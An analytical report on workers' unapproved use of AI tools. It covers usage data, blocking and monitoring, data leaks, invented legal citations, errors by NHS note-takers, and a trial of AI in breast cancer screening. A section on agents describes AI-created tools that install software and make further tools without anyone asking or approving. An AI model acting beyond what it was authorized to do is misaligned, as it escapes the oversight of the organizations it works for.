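The 41% supports the claim that many people won't wait for their employer, but it doesn't measure unsanctioned use, because some of these employers allowed chatbots without promoting them. Across the whole survey, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged use, 21% said it was allowed and only about 6% said it was prohibited.

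Employers' encouragement was associated with more AI use than providing an in-house chatbot was, the opposite of what one would expect if staff were mainly waiting for a tool. Many may instead have been waiting to hear that using AI was acceptable. The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found that the gap between men's and women's use shrank from about 12 percentage points to 5 where employers encouraged it. Approval therefore seems to bring in cautious people who were not using AI, as well as giving existing users an approved way to use it.

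Unsanctioned use may not fall if more employees start using AI. Suppose that all of the 41% used personal tools and that none of the new users would otherwise have used AI. At a workplace where 93% of staff use AI, personal use falls below its old level only if fewer than 44% of users have a personal tool (0.41 ÷ 0.93). Unsanctioned use could therefore become a much smaller share of all AI use even if the number of employees involved stays the same.

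Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive. An employer may encourage AI because its staff already use it. But companies' observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so many similar employers had chosen different policies. Researchers could use that variation to study unsanctioned use if they asked workers which tools their employers had approved.

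Restrictions probably keep some people from using AI altogether. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), many Danish workers who did not use ChatGPT named employer restrictions as a main barrier. The argument that people bypass restrictions concerns those who are not deterred, and a hospital that looks only at them will overestimate how often delay leads to unsanctioned use.

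### Accounts before and after approval

The closest data to a before-and-after comparison comes from Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling what employees do online. Netskope counted how many of its customers' AI users signed in with personal accounts and how many with accounts their organization managed. The figures for all industries run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). The figures in Netskope's separate health care report run from December 2024 to December 2025.

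| Accounts used | All industries, start | All industries, end | Health care, start | Health care, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 82% | 32% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Managed only | 21% | 53% | 12% | 56% |

Netskope's published figures for all industries (78% falling to 47% for personal accounts) appear to include people who used both kinds of account, so the table subtracts those people. The health care figures appear to exclude them already. Including them would put 42% of health care users on personal accounts at the end of the period, close to the 43% in Healthcare Digital's *Netskope Threat Labs*.

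This is a big change in one year, in the direction that supporters of approved tools predict. However, the number of people using AI in the average organization tripled over the period covered by the all-industry figures. An organization that started with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would end with 300, 141 of them on personal accounts. The number of people on personal accounts would therefore rise by about 80%, even though their share of users fell.

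It is even possible that nobody gave up a personal account. All 78 original users with personal accounts could have kept them, while 63 of the 200 newcomers opened one and the other 137 used only managed accounts. Approved tools would then have attracted new users without getting any existing users to give up their personal accounts. This is unlikely, but only data that follow individuals could rule it out. Netskope gives no comparable growth figure for health care, where the number of people using personal accounts would have risen if total users had slightly more than doubled.

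The number of people who use both personal and managed accounts has grown mostly because more people now have managed accounts. Among users of managed accounts across all industries, the share who also used personal ones barely changed, from 16% to 15%, and in health care it fell from 29% to 15%. Netskope takes the growth as a sign that approved tools still lack convenience or features, which may well be true.

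People who use a personal account alongside an approved one are the clearest case of residual unsanctioned use, the use that continues after an approved tool is available. In Netskope's data, about one in seven users of an approved account also uses a personal one. The true share is probably higher, because Netskope's data, like Cisco's, excludes phones on mobile connections. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used their employer's tools, so at least 12% used both. That is at least 29% of those who used an employer's tool. But some employers permit personal accounts, so not all of this use is unsanctioned.

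The traffic data also do not show which customers approved a tool during the year, or when. Personal use may have fallen partly because some organizations blocked it, or because some users moved to their phones.

Counting conversations gives a different result from counting users. In data from the security company LayerX, published in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Another 8% or so took place on free or personal plans that people had signed in to with a work email address. These made up 14% of the conversations under corporate identities. If those plans were unapproved, a hospital that identified approved use by email address would wrongly count these conversations as approved.

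The results also varied between products with similar names. More than 60% of conversations in Microsoft's consumer Copilot were under personal identities, compared with about 9% in the version for Microsoft 365 customers. An employee who has heard that the company approved "Copilot" could easily open the wrong one.

### Blocking, monitoring and substitution

The Australian operators rarely relied on a single response to unsanctioned use. Their measures differ in what they change for staff and in what the operator can still see.

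| Response | Effect on staff | What the operator can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Makes public tools harder to use on work devices | Attempts on work devices, but not a switch to phones |
| Monitoring | Raises the chance of discovery on work devices | Use on work devices |
| Warnings | Remind people of the rules as they open a tool | Whatever it already monitors |
| Substitution | Reduces what staff gain from an outside tool | Use of the approved tool |
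| Training | Changes what people think is safe or allowed | Nothing new |

Blocking has some evidence in its favour besides the operator that reported no unsanctioned use. Netskope found that 90% of organizations block at least some AI applications. It concludes that blocking has been very effective, because the average organization went only from using six applications to eight in a year, while the number Netskope tracked grew fivefold to more than 1,600. But few employees would want most of those applications anyway, so the small rise may not be due to blocking. Blocking an unpopular application is also easy when staff can open a good alternative, which may be why all the Australian operators could block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, as their government had advised.

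Blocking every public chatbot is harder. Interviewees said staff can photograph a screen and use their own phones, where managers "can't see it at all". National bans have had similar problems. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, productivity recovered quickly and there was a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found no evidence that restrictions reduced the use of ChatGPT in scientific writing, and use was generally higher in countries that prohibited it. An employer's ban may deter more people because an employer can dismiss them, but it is also easier to evade.

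Blocking a public chatbot could be worthwhile even if some employees get around the block. Suppose 100 employees use the chatbot on work computers, and a block makes 60 stop and 40 switch to their phones. If each remaining user does as much harm as before, total harm falls by 60%. It rises only if use on a phone is more than two and a half times as harmful as use on a work computer (100 ÷ 40). That could happen if monitoring on work computers had been catching most of the dangerous uploads, but it is unlikely if nobody had been looking at the logs.

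Many operators preferred monitoring, often followed by a conversation rather than a punishment. This fits Haag and Eckhardt's expectation that people hide their use when managers enforce rules consistently. But managers who see a lot of use and no disaster may come to accept it without deciding to. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this risk normalization, and some of their interviewees gave the lack of serious harm as a reason not to act.

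Replacing public tools with approved ones was a dominant strategy, and several operators restricted public tools only after providing an approved one. That order makes sense because staff who have an approved tool gain less by evading a block. Blocking first can still prevent early habits from forming, which is perhaps what the one exception did.

Almost all the operators also trained their staff or tried to raise awareness. The training covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned unsanctioned AI directly. Staff could therefore finish a course knowing that customer records are confidential but not whether they may ask ChatGPT to rewrite an email.

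### A model in which bans fail by assumption

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) argue mathematically against prohibition. They model an organization whose employees use AI through personal accounts, and calculate how much risk remains at five levels of "governance maturity". They drew on 24 research studies and six guides to managing AI risks.

The main result is a "gap": the share of the protection needed that an organization cannot enforce. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of what the frameworks cover can be enforced when the account belongs to an employee. Their figures imply that the frameworks cover about 92% of the risks on paper, so the gap at the start is

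1 − 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.77.

The organization then closes the gap by adding technical controls from seven families, such as software that detects confidential data on its way out. With n families in place,

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × n/7).

| Level | Main measures | Control families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A written ban | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | Informal guidance, limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 | 0.67 |
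| Guardrails | Approved workflows, training, data and web filters | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | Named accountability, controls on cloud services and access | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimized | Continuous monitoring, automatic enforcement | 7 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings report that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. In their equation, the gap stays exactly at the baseline because they define prohibition as a ban with no technical controls, which sets n to zero and removes everything that could reduce the gap. The model leaves out employees who obey the ban and those who ignore it and hide what they do.

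In practice, organizations often enforce their bans. An organization that blocked chatbots with a web filter would have one control family in place and a gap of 0.67, and its policy would no longer count as pure prohibition in the model. The Australian operator that blocked AI tools early is closer to this case than to a written ban.

To test the results' sensitivity, the researchers varied the assumed 25% between 15% and 40%. The starting gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, but more controls always left a smaller gap. They acknowledge that the equations guarantee this and that the model is "directional", not empirical. The model can illustrate the claim that bans don't work, but it is not evidence for that claim.

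The model is no better as evidence that approved tools replace unsanctioned ones. Bello and Hastings recommend an approved tool and training, but they did not quantify the effect of either because they had no defensible way to measure it. In the model, an organization could therefore give every employee an excellent approved chatbot without changing its gap. To test for substitution, the model would need to include how many people use personal accounts and how a ban or an approved tool changes that number. Bello and Hastings propose laboratory tests with scripted employees, which could measure how well the controls catch leaks but not whether real employees would change their behaviour.

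### Unapproved purposes inside approved tools

An academic children's hospital launched a chatbot designed to handle patient information securely, according to *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*. The launch came in November 2023, after consumer chatbots had spread rapidly. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, doctors kept using an approved model throughout a two-month pilot, gradually shifting from clinical reasoning towards documentation, summaries and communication. The pilot suggests that people can learn which tasks an approved tool suits, but their use of it does not show whether they stopped using other tools.

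Such records can also reveal unsanctioned use within approved tools. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analysed 30,503 conversations in a tool meant for staff who do not treat patients. Most were about tasks such as emails and documents, but some required clinical judgment. The researchers think these probably came from a few clinicians who used this tool even though the centre had others for their roles. If the centre had approved the tool only for office work, those conversations were unsanctioned, although the approved system recorded them.

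A record helps only if somebody responsible for patients' safety reads it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national system of hospitals, and its inspector general's June 2026 report on chatbots that staff used in clinical work, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), found limited coordination with the department's patient safety programme. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that health systems need to combine speed with transparent governance that involves the people affected. A hospital that only speeds up approval may move its doctors' questions from their phones to its own servers without learning more about which answers were wrong.

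## What harm unsanctioned use has done, and what agents change

Faster approval matters more if unsanctioned use does more harm than approved use. Unsanctioned use can leak confidential data, lead people to rely on incorrect work, and leave no record of who wrote or decided something. The best evidence comes from courts, where each side has a reason to check what the other files. There is much less evidence about harm to patients.

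### Leaked data

*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that in 2023 Samsung discovered employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and then banned generative AI tools for its staff. Once the code was on another company's computers, Samsung no longer controlled who could see it, though this does not mean a competitor saw it.

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. One in five organizations said they had had a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none.

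In the 2026 edition of IBM's report, the average cost of a breach was $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). The news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that the share of incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled to 43%, and that the average cost of those incidents had also risen.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organizations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
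| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Breaches involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Organizations reporting an attack on their own AI models or applications | 13% | More than 20% |
| Share of those that lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% | 92% |

The 20% is a share of organizations, while Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of incidents, so the two may not be strictly comparable. The rise also doesn't show that unapproved AI became more dangerous. If twice as many employees used it, it would be involved in about twice as many breaches even if each use was as safe as before.

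The $670,000 difference is a correlation. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security or more data scattered across cloud services, either of which could make a breach more expensive. Location alone could explain the difference. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $4.03 million in Germany. If the group with a lot of shadow AI had 11 percentage points more American organizations and 11 fewer German ones, its average would be about $680,000 higher even if shadow AI made no difference. Higher spending could also lead to more reported shadow AI, because a company that spends heavily on investigating a breach is more likely to find out what its staff were using.

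The study also cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because every organization in it had already had one. If staff used unapproved AI at 90% of breached organizations, that would be alarming only if the figure were much lower, say 30%, at organizations without a breach.

The evidence on what data leaks is better. Of incidents involving shadow AI, 65% exposed personal information and 40% exposed intellectual property. Of all breaches, 53% exposed customers' personal information and 33% exposed intellectual property. The higher rates are consistent with employees pasting customer records and source code into chatbots, but they do not show that this caused the breaches.

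### Invented citations

A language model can cite a court case that does not exist, with a plausible name and number. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The true number of fake citations is higher, since Charlotin does not track those that no court has dealt with.

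The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which is on pace for about 200. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But the recent figures will probably rise somewhat. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter so far, so Charlotin must still be adding older ones.

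Most lawyers in the database receive a warning or a modest bill. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's American entries in October. Of the 587 entries that involved lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of money, which could include opponents' legal costs as well as fines. The median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000. Professional sanctions were recorded in 116 of the 587 entries. In one 2026 case, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing clients in an insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

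Nobody knows how many of these cases involved unapproved tools, because the database does not record whether a firm had approved the tool. In 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%), the person responsible had no lawyer and therefore no employer to approve anything. Lawyers who work alone don't need anyone's approval either. Among the entries involving lawyers, 79% do not identify the tool. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the 117 that do, but 30 to 40 of them involve a product sold to lawyers, which the firm had probably paid for.

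The best documented case of an unapproved tool comes from *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 one of its lawyers drafted two motions, and a partner added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The partner sent back one set of changes at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. The first lawyer checked the additions for typing errors but not for accuracy, because the team expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. A more senior partner scanned that motion within about fifteen minutes. The prisoner's lawyers then found five false citations and suggested that AI might have produced them.

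Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required lawyers to get written permission before using ChatGPT for legal research and to check every result by traditional methods. In January 2025 it also gave them CoCounsel, an AI research product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The partner knew the policy and had an approved alternative, but used ChatGPT anyway. Delay in providing a tool therefore does not explain this residual unsanctioned use.

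The judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The judge thought the reprimands and modest fines that had become common in such cases were too weak to deter anyone. The firm's policy had not stopped the partner, but it protected the firm from punishment because the judge ruled that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct" (ABA Journal, *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*).

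### Missing records of who wrote what

When the false citations were discovered, Butler Snow did not know whether its other filings contained more. Its lawyers checked every citation in 40 federal cases. The firm then paid a second firm to do the same, and 28 lawyers there checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications. A reliable record of when the partner had used ChatGPT, and for what, would have made most of this work unnecessary.

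In other cases, it matters who wrote the text. English courts accept a victim personal statement, in which someone affected by a crime describes its effect on them. In a case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep". Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes the case from a Guardian report. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The force removed the officer from frontline duty.

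It is unclear whether the force had approved Copilot, but it probably had not approved this use of it. The harm goes beyond possible mistakes, because even if every fact in the statement was true, the court could not tell which feelings the mother had expressed and which the software had added. The court learned that Copilot had been used only because the prompt was discovered.

Some users may not think of the tool as AI. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation for this "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes an article reporting that the Guardian understood the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A rule against unapproved chatbots may not help someone who believes they are only using a search engine.

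### AI note-takers in the NHS

In June 2025 NHS England, which then led the English health service, sent a letter warning about unapproved AI note-takers, which listen to a consultation and write it up. It wrote that products that did not meet its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The letter named risks to patients' safety and data. It also made the local hospital trust, general practice or individual clinician liable for using such a product, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reported.

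Following the rules was hard for a small practice, which had to assess the tool's safety and privacy risks under the supervision of a clinician trained in software safety. SSLMCs, which represents local family doctors, thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint such a person, and noted that many regional boards could not yet help consistently. NHS England opened a registry of suppliers in January 2026, seven months after the warning. Until then, a practice could do the checks largely by itself, go without a note-taker or break the rules. This fits the argument that slow approval leads to hidden use, but nobody appears to have counted how many practices chose each option.

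The documented errors do not clearly come from unapproved tools. The most detailed case, which Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, involved an approved one. A man in his twenties who had been to hospital with tonsillitis was invited to a screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool in an NHS-approved document system. The summary listed diabetes, probable heart disease and medication for them, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A member of staff had noticed the errors but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. A nurse worked out what had happened when the man came in for a blood test.

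In 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected more examples. One note left the word "null" out of a test result of "null demyelination" (no damage to the coating around the nerves), so the patient was told of nerve damage they did not have. Another wrongly recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, 27 AI note-takers were in use in England, and patients were often the ones who spotted the errors. The examples are not sorted by whether the tool was approved.

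*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British family doctors, of whom 141 were using an AI note-taker in August 2025. Of these, 45 said it made errors often or always, and 20 of those 45 described errors with significant or critical implications. But 78 of the 141 thought its notes were better than standard ones, so the errors don't justify assuming that patients would be safer if doctors went back to typing their notes.

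None of these sources traces an injury to an unapproved tool. England's health care safety investigator, HSSIB, is examining whether AI note-takers have contributed to patient harm in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB warns in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that the routes for reporting AI incidents may not yet be mature enough to reveal new risks.

### The same model with and without approval

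A model is about equally likely to be wrong whether a doctor asks it a question through the hospital's approved account or on a phone without approval. But approval can change where the patient's data goes, whether anyone checks the answer and whether a record of it is kept.

For wrong answers, what matters most is checking. The number of errors that get through is

uses × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

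If a model is wrong 2% of the time and a wary doctor using it on a phone catches 80% of its errors, four errors get through in every 1,000 uses. If the hospital trains its doctors and they catch 90%, two get through. But if doctors trust the approved tool more and catch only 70%, six get through. These figures are invented. Without real data comparing how carefully people check approved and unapproved tools, it is not clear that unsanctioned use leads to more wrong work than sanctioned use of the same model.

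Court cases give some reason to doubt it. Products made for lawyers also invent material, at rates of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In *United States v. Farris*, an appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, the product Butler Snow had approved. According to Vaquill AI, the court noted that even tools from trusted legal technology companies can make errors. If the Butler Snow partner had taken citations from CoCounsel without checking them, the result might have been much the same. The partner broke both the firm's rule about which tool to use and its rule that lawyers must verify citations, but the verification rule was more important.

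Approval makes a clearer difference to leaks. A hospital can sign a contract that limits what a supplier does with patients' data, and it can close an employee's account when they leave. It can do neither with a personal account. However, an approved tool with access to the whole patient database could expose far more in one breach than a doctor who pastes in a few records. A high share of organizations in IBM's studies lacked proper access controls, which suggests that many do not manage this risk well.

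Approval also makes errors easier to trace. The false diabetes entry was labeled as written by Annie, so the patient could find out where it came from. If a doctor had pasted in a summary from a private chatbot, the same entry would have looked like the doctor's own work. An investigator might have concluded that the doctor had confused two patients, and would have had no reason to check other records for similar errors.

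Unsanctioned use is probably worse than sanctioned use of the same model, mainly because of leaks and missing records. How much worse depends on whether the institution controls access to the approved tool and keeps a useful record. If it does neither, approval may mainly change who is to blame when something goes wrong.

### Why the harm is hard to count

Errors from hidden AI use are hard to count. Suppose approved and unapproved tools each cause 100 errors in a hospital, and staff eventually notice half of them. If staff trace 80% of the errors they notice to AI when the tool keeps a log, but only 10% when a doctor used the tool secretly, the hospital will record 40 errors from approved tools and five from unapproved ones. The unapproved tools will appear to cause one-eighth as many errors as the approved ones, even though both caused the same number.

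The shortage of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that unsanctioned use is safe, and so is the finding that none of the Australian infrastructure operators reported a major incident. But there isn't necessarily a lot of hidden harm, since many of the tasks people use chatbots for, such as rewriting an email, can do little damage.

Courts know more about invented citations than hospitals know about AI errors because a citation is easy to check. Anyone can look up the case, and opposing lawyers have a good reason to. An error in a medical note is harder to prove, and the patient, who may be best placed to notice it, often never reads the note.

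Butler Snow's review suggests a way around the problem, because the reviewers examined the filings themselves and did not need lawyers to admit using ChatGPT. Courts could do the same with a random sample of filings from different firms, which would show how often false citations go unnoticed. Hospitals could compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients agreed. Neither study would show which tool caused each error unless the writer was willing to say, but both would give a much better estimate of the total number of errors.

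### How agents change the harm

An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, using its user's permissions. The model decides on a step, such as opening a file, then the software carries it out and returns the result so the model can decide on the next step. This loop can continue for a long time without anyone approving each action.

Suppose a hospital clerk wants to remind patients about their appointments. With a chatbot, the clerk pastes in some details, gets back a draft and sends it. With an agent, the clerk only describes the job, and the agent opens the calendar, looks up the patients, writes the messages and sends them.

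This changes all three kinds of harm. The chatbot receives only what the clerk pastes in, whereas the agent can read anything the clerk's account can open, perhaps tens of thousands of records. A mistake in the chatbot's draft is harmless if the clerk notices it before sending, but the agent may send a mistake to every patient before the clerk notices. The hospital's system may then record only that the clerk's account sent the messages, not whether the clerk or the agent wrote them. Approved agents can cause the same problems, and many organizations are not ready for them. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), fewer than half of organizations actively secure the digital identities that agents and other software use.

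Most of the evidence about how far agents have spread concerns programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a security company's data on nearly 10,000 developers' working environments, in which about half of the developers had installed at least one connector that gives AI systems access to tools or data. A study of about 128,000 software projects on GitHub estimated that 22% to 29% used coding agents. Hospital clerks and nurses probably use agents much less, and the Australian infrastructure operators reported no unsanctioned agents.

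### Tools that make more tools

In *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved technology grow much faster, for three reasons. Building a small tool, such as a script that sorts incoming email, takes almost no effort with an agent. Agents can install and run software with their user's permissions, without waiting for the IT department. They also leave behind tools that nobody approved, some of which use AI to make more tools without being asked.

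Before agents, the number of unapproved tools tended to level off. Employees acquired new ones at some rate, while old ones disappeared because the IT department found them or people stopped using them. As the total grew, more tools disappeared each month, until losses matched gains. With agents, the tools themselves also add to the total:

next month's total = this month's total × (1 − d + s × f) + r × A,

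where d is the share of tools that disappear each month, f is the share that are themselves agents, s is the number of new tools each of those makes per month, r is the number of tools each user of an unapproved agent makes per month, and A is the number of such users.

If s × f is greater than d, the total grows exponentially, because tools create new ones faster than old ones disappear. Otherwise, the total still levels off, though at a higher number.

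Suppose an organization has 100 employees, who all use unapproved agents from the start and each make one tool every two months, or 50 a month in total. One tool in ten is itself an agent and makes one new tool a month, so s × f is 10%. Each month, 5% of existing tools disappear. The organization has 50 tools at the end of the first month. During the second, it loses an average of 2.5, the agents among the tools make five more, and employees make another 50, for a total of 102.5. The table compares this case with one where 15% of tools disappear each month, and with an organization without agents, where employees acquire only five tools a month and 5% disappear.

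| After | No agents, 5% removed | Agents, 15% removed | Agents, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46 | 460 | 796 |
| 2 years | 71 | 708 | 2,225 |
| 5 years | 95 | 954 | 17,679 |
| Eventually | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

Faster removal prevents exponential growth, but the organization still ends up with ten times as many unapproved tools as it would without agents. Small changes in the assumptions also change the result a lot. If each unapproved agent makes a new tool only every three months, the total levels off at 3,000 even with 5% removal.

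Canale and Soulis call this "an argument, not a measurement". Their example uses illustrative rates, and they do not claim that any organization has passed the threshold. Their equation produces exponential growth once s × f exceeds d, but growth in a real organization would reach limits. The last column would give each employee 177 unapproved tools after five years, and people would run out of useful jobs for them or money to run them long before then. Many small scripts also stop working when other software changes, so the natural rate of removal could be high.

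The model also counts unapproved tools without accounting for the harm they do, so a script that renames holiday photos counts as much as one that sends messages to patients. An organization with thousands of unapproved tools could therefore have less to worry about than one with a single dangerous tool.

If the argument is right, though, the main remedy for unsanctioned chatbots would work less well for agents. Offering staff an approved agent reduces A, the number of people who use unapproved ones, but A does not affect whether growth is exponential. In the example with 5% removal, halving A means the five-year total is reached only about 14 months later. An approved agent can also leave behind scripts that nobody has approved. So besides providing a good agent, an organization would have to control what agents may create and install, and remove what it does not want.

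An organization could estimate its own position by recording how many unapproved tools it finds each month, how many disappear, and how many were created by another tool rather than a person. The counts would be too low because detection is only partial, but they would still improve on the present evidence, since Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such tools create new ones without human involvement.

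## Whether institutions use the time, and when waiting lowers total harm

When a hospital delays approving AI, some staff use it anyway, and some of that use leaks data or leaves no record. Waiting can still reduce total harm if the hospital spends the time making later use safer. Breast cancer screening in Sweden is the best example of health services doing this.

### The Swedish mammography trial

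In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Breast radiologists are scarce and take years to train, so researchers at Lund University ran a trial, MASAI, to test whether software could do part of the work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

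Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in the standard way or with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The researchers then counted "interval cancers", cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if there was none.

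| Measure | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 89 | 75 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 48 | 38 |

The rise in detection is statistically significant and came without more false alarms. The fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82 according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show only that AI would not raise the number by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded.

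Based on the percentages, screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early usually helps. Others might never have made the woman ill. According to *AI-stöd vid Mammografi* (Sjödin, 2025), AI increased the detection of invasive cancers by 24% and of "in situ" cancers, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue, by 51%. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than the increase in detection.

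The trial took four years and nine months from the first woman's enrolment to the final results. Enrolment took 20 months, and the researchers then had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. They published useful results before the trial ended, reporting in 2023 that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and later that it increased detection by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

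This delay was very different from leaving a proposal in a committee's inbox. The researchers had decided in advance what to measure and when to stop. Half of the women had their mammograms read with AI during the trial, so the health service gained experience as well as evidence. The delay probably caused little hidden use of AI, because a radiologist can't easily run a screening programme's software on a phone.

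### What screening programmes did next

Sweden's 21 regions run its health care, and several did not wait for the final results. The Capio St. Göran hospital in Stockholm introduced AI reading in 2023, and by May 2025 six regions planned to follow, according to Sjödin. Region Skåne, which includes Lund, first commissioned a 93-page review of the evidence, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024). A few months later, Region Skåne (2024) concluded with moderate certainty that one radiologist with AI was at least as good as two radiologists, and that clinics could use the method.

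The region's preparation was thorough but not fully independent, since the review's expert group included Kristina Lång, who led the trial. National guidance was slower. In 2023 the National Board of Health and Welfare described AI reading only as a possible future development. AI Sweden's *Responsible Use of AI in breast cancer screening* attributes the limited use of AI in health care partly to legal uncertainty and insufficient guidance from national agencies. The project it describes ran from April 2025 to April 2026 and aimed to build a prototype of the support regions needed. Some regions were therefore using the method before they had national support for using it responsibly.

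Britain decided to run its own larger trial, EDITH. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it was due to start that April. It received ethical approval in November 2025 and began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, about 19 months late. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the National Health Service will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice.

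The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. A third will have their mammograms read by two people, as is standard. For another third, AI will replace the second reader and check for cancers the first reader missed. For the rest, AI will determine whether one or two people read the mammogram, much as in Sweden.

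Although MASAI went well, EDITH should provide evidence that MASAI could not. British women wait three years between screenings, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow than in Sweden. EDITH will test several AI products, one at each centre, whereas the Swedish trial tested only one. The researchers will also compare results by age, ethnicity and income, and design a way to monitor the software after a national rollout.

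The Swedish figures leave it uncertain how much harm, if any, waiting would do. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year. If AI reduced interval cancers there by as much as it appeared to in Sweden, there would be about 440 fewer for each year of screening, but the confidence interval runs from about 1,300 fewer to about 670 more. A minister could reasonably adopt AI now on the basis of the most likely figure, or wait because AI might increase interval cancers.

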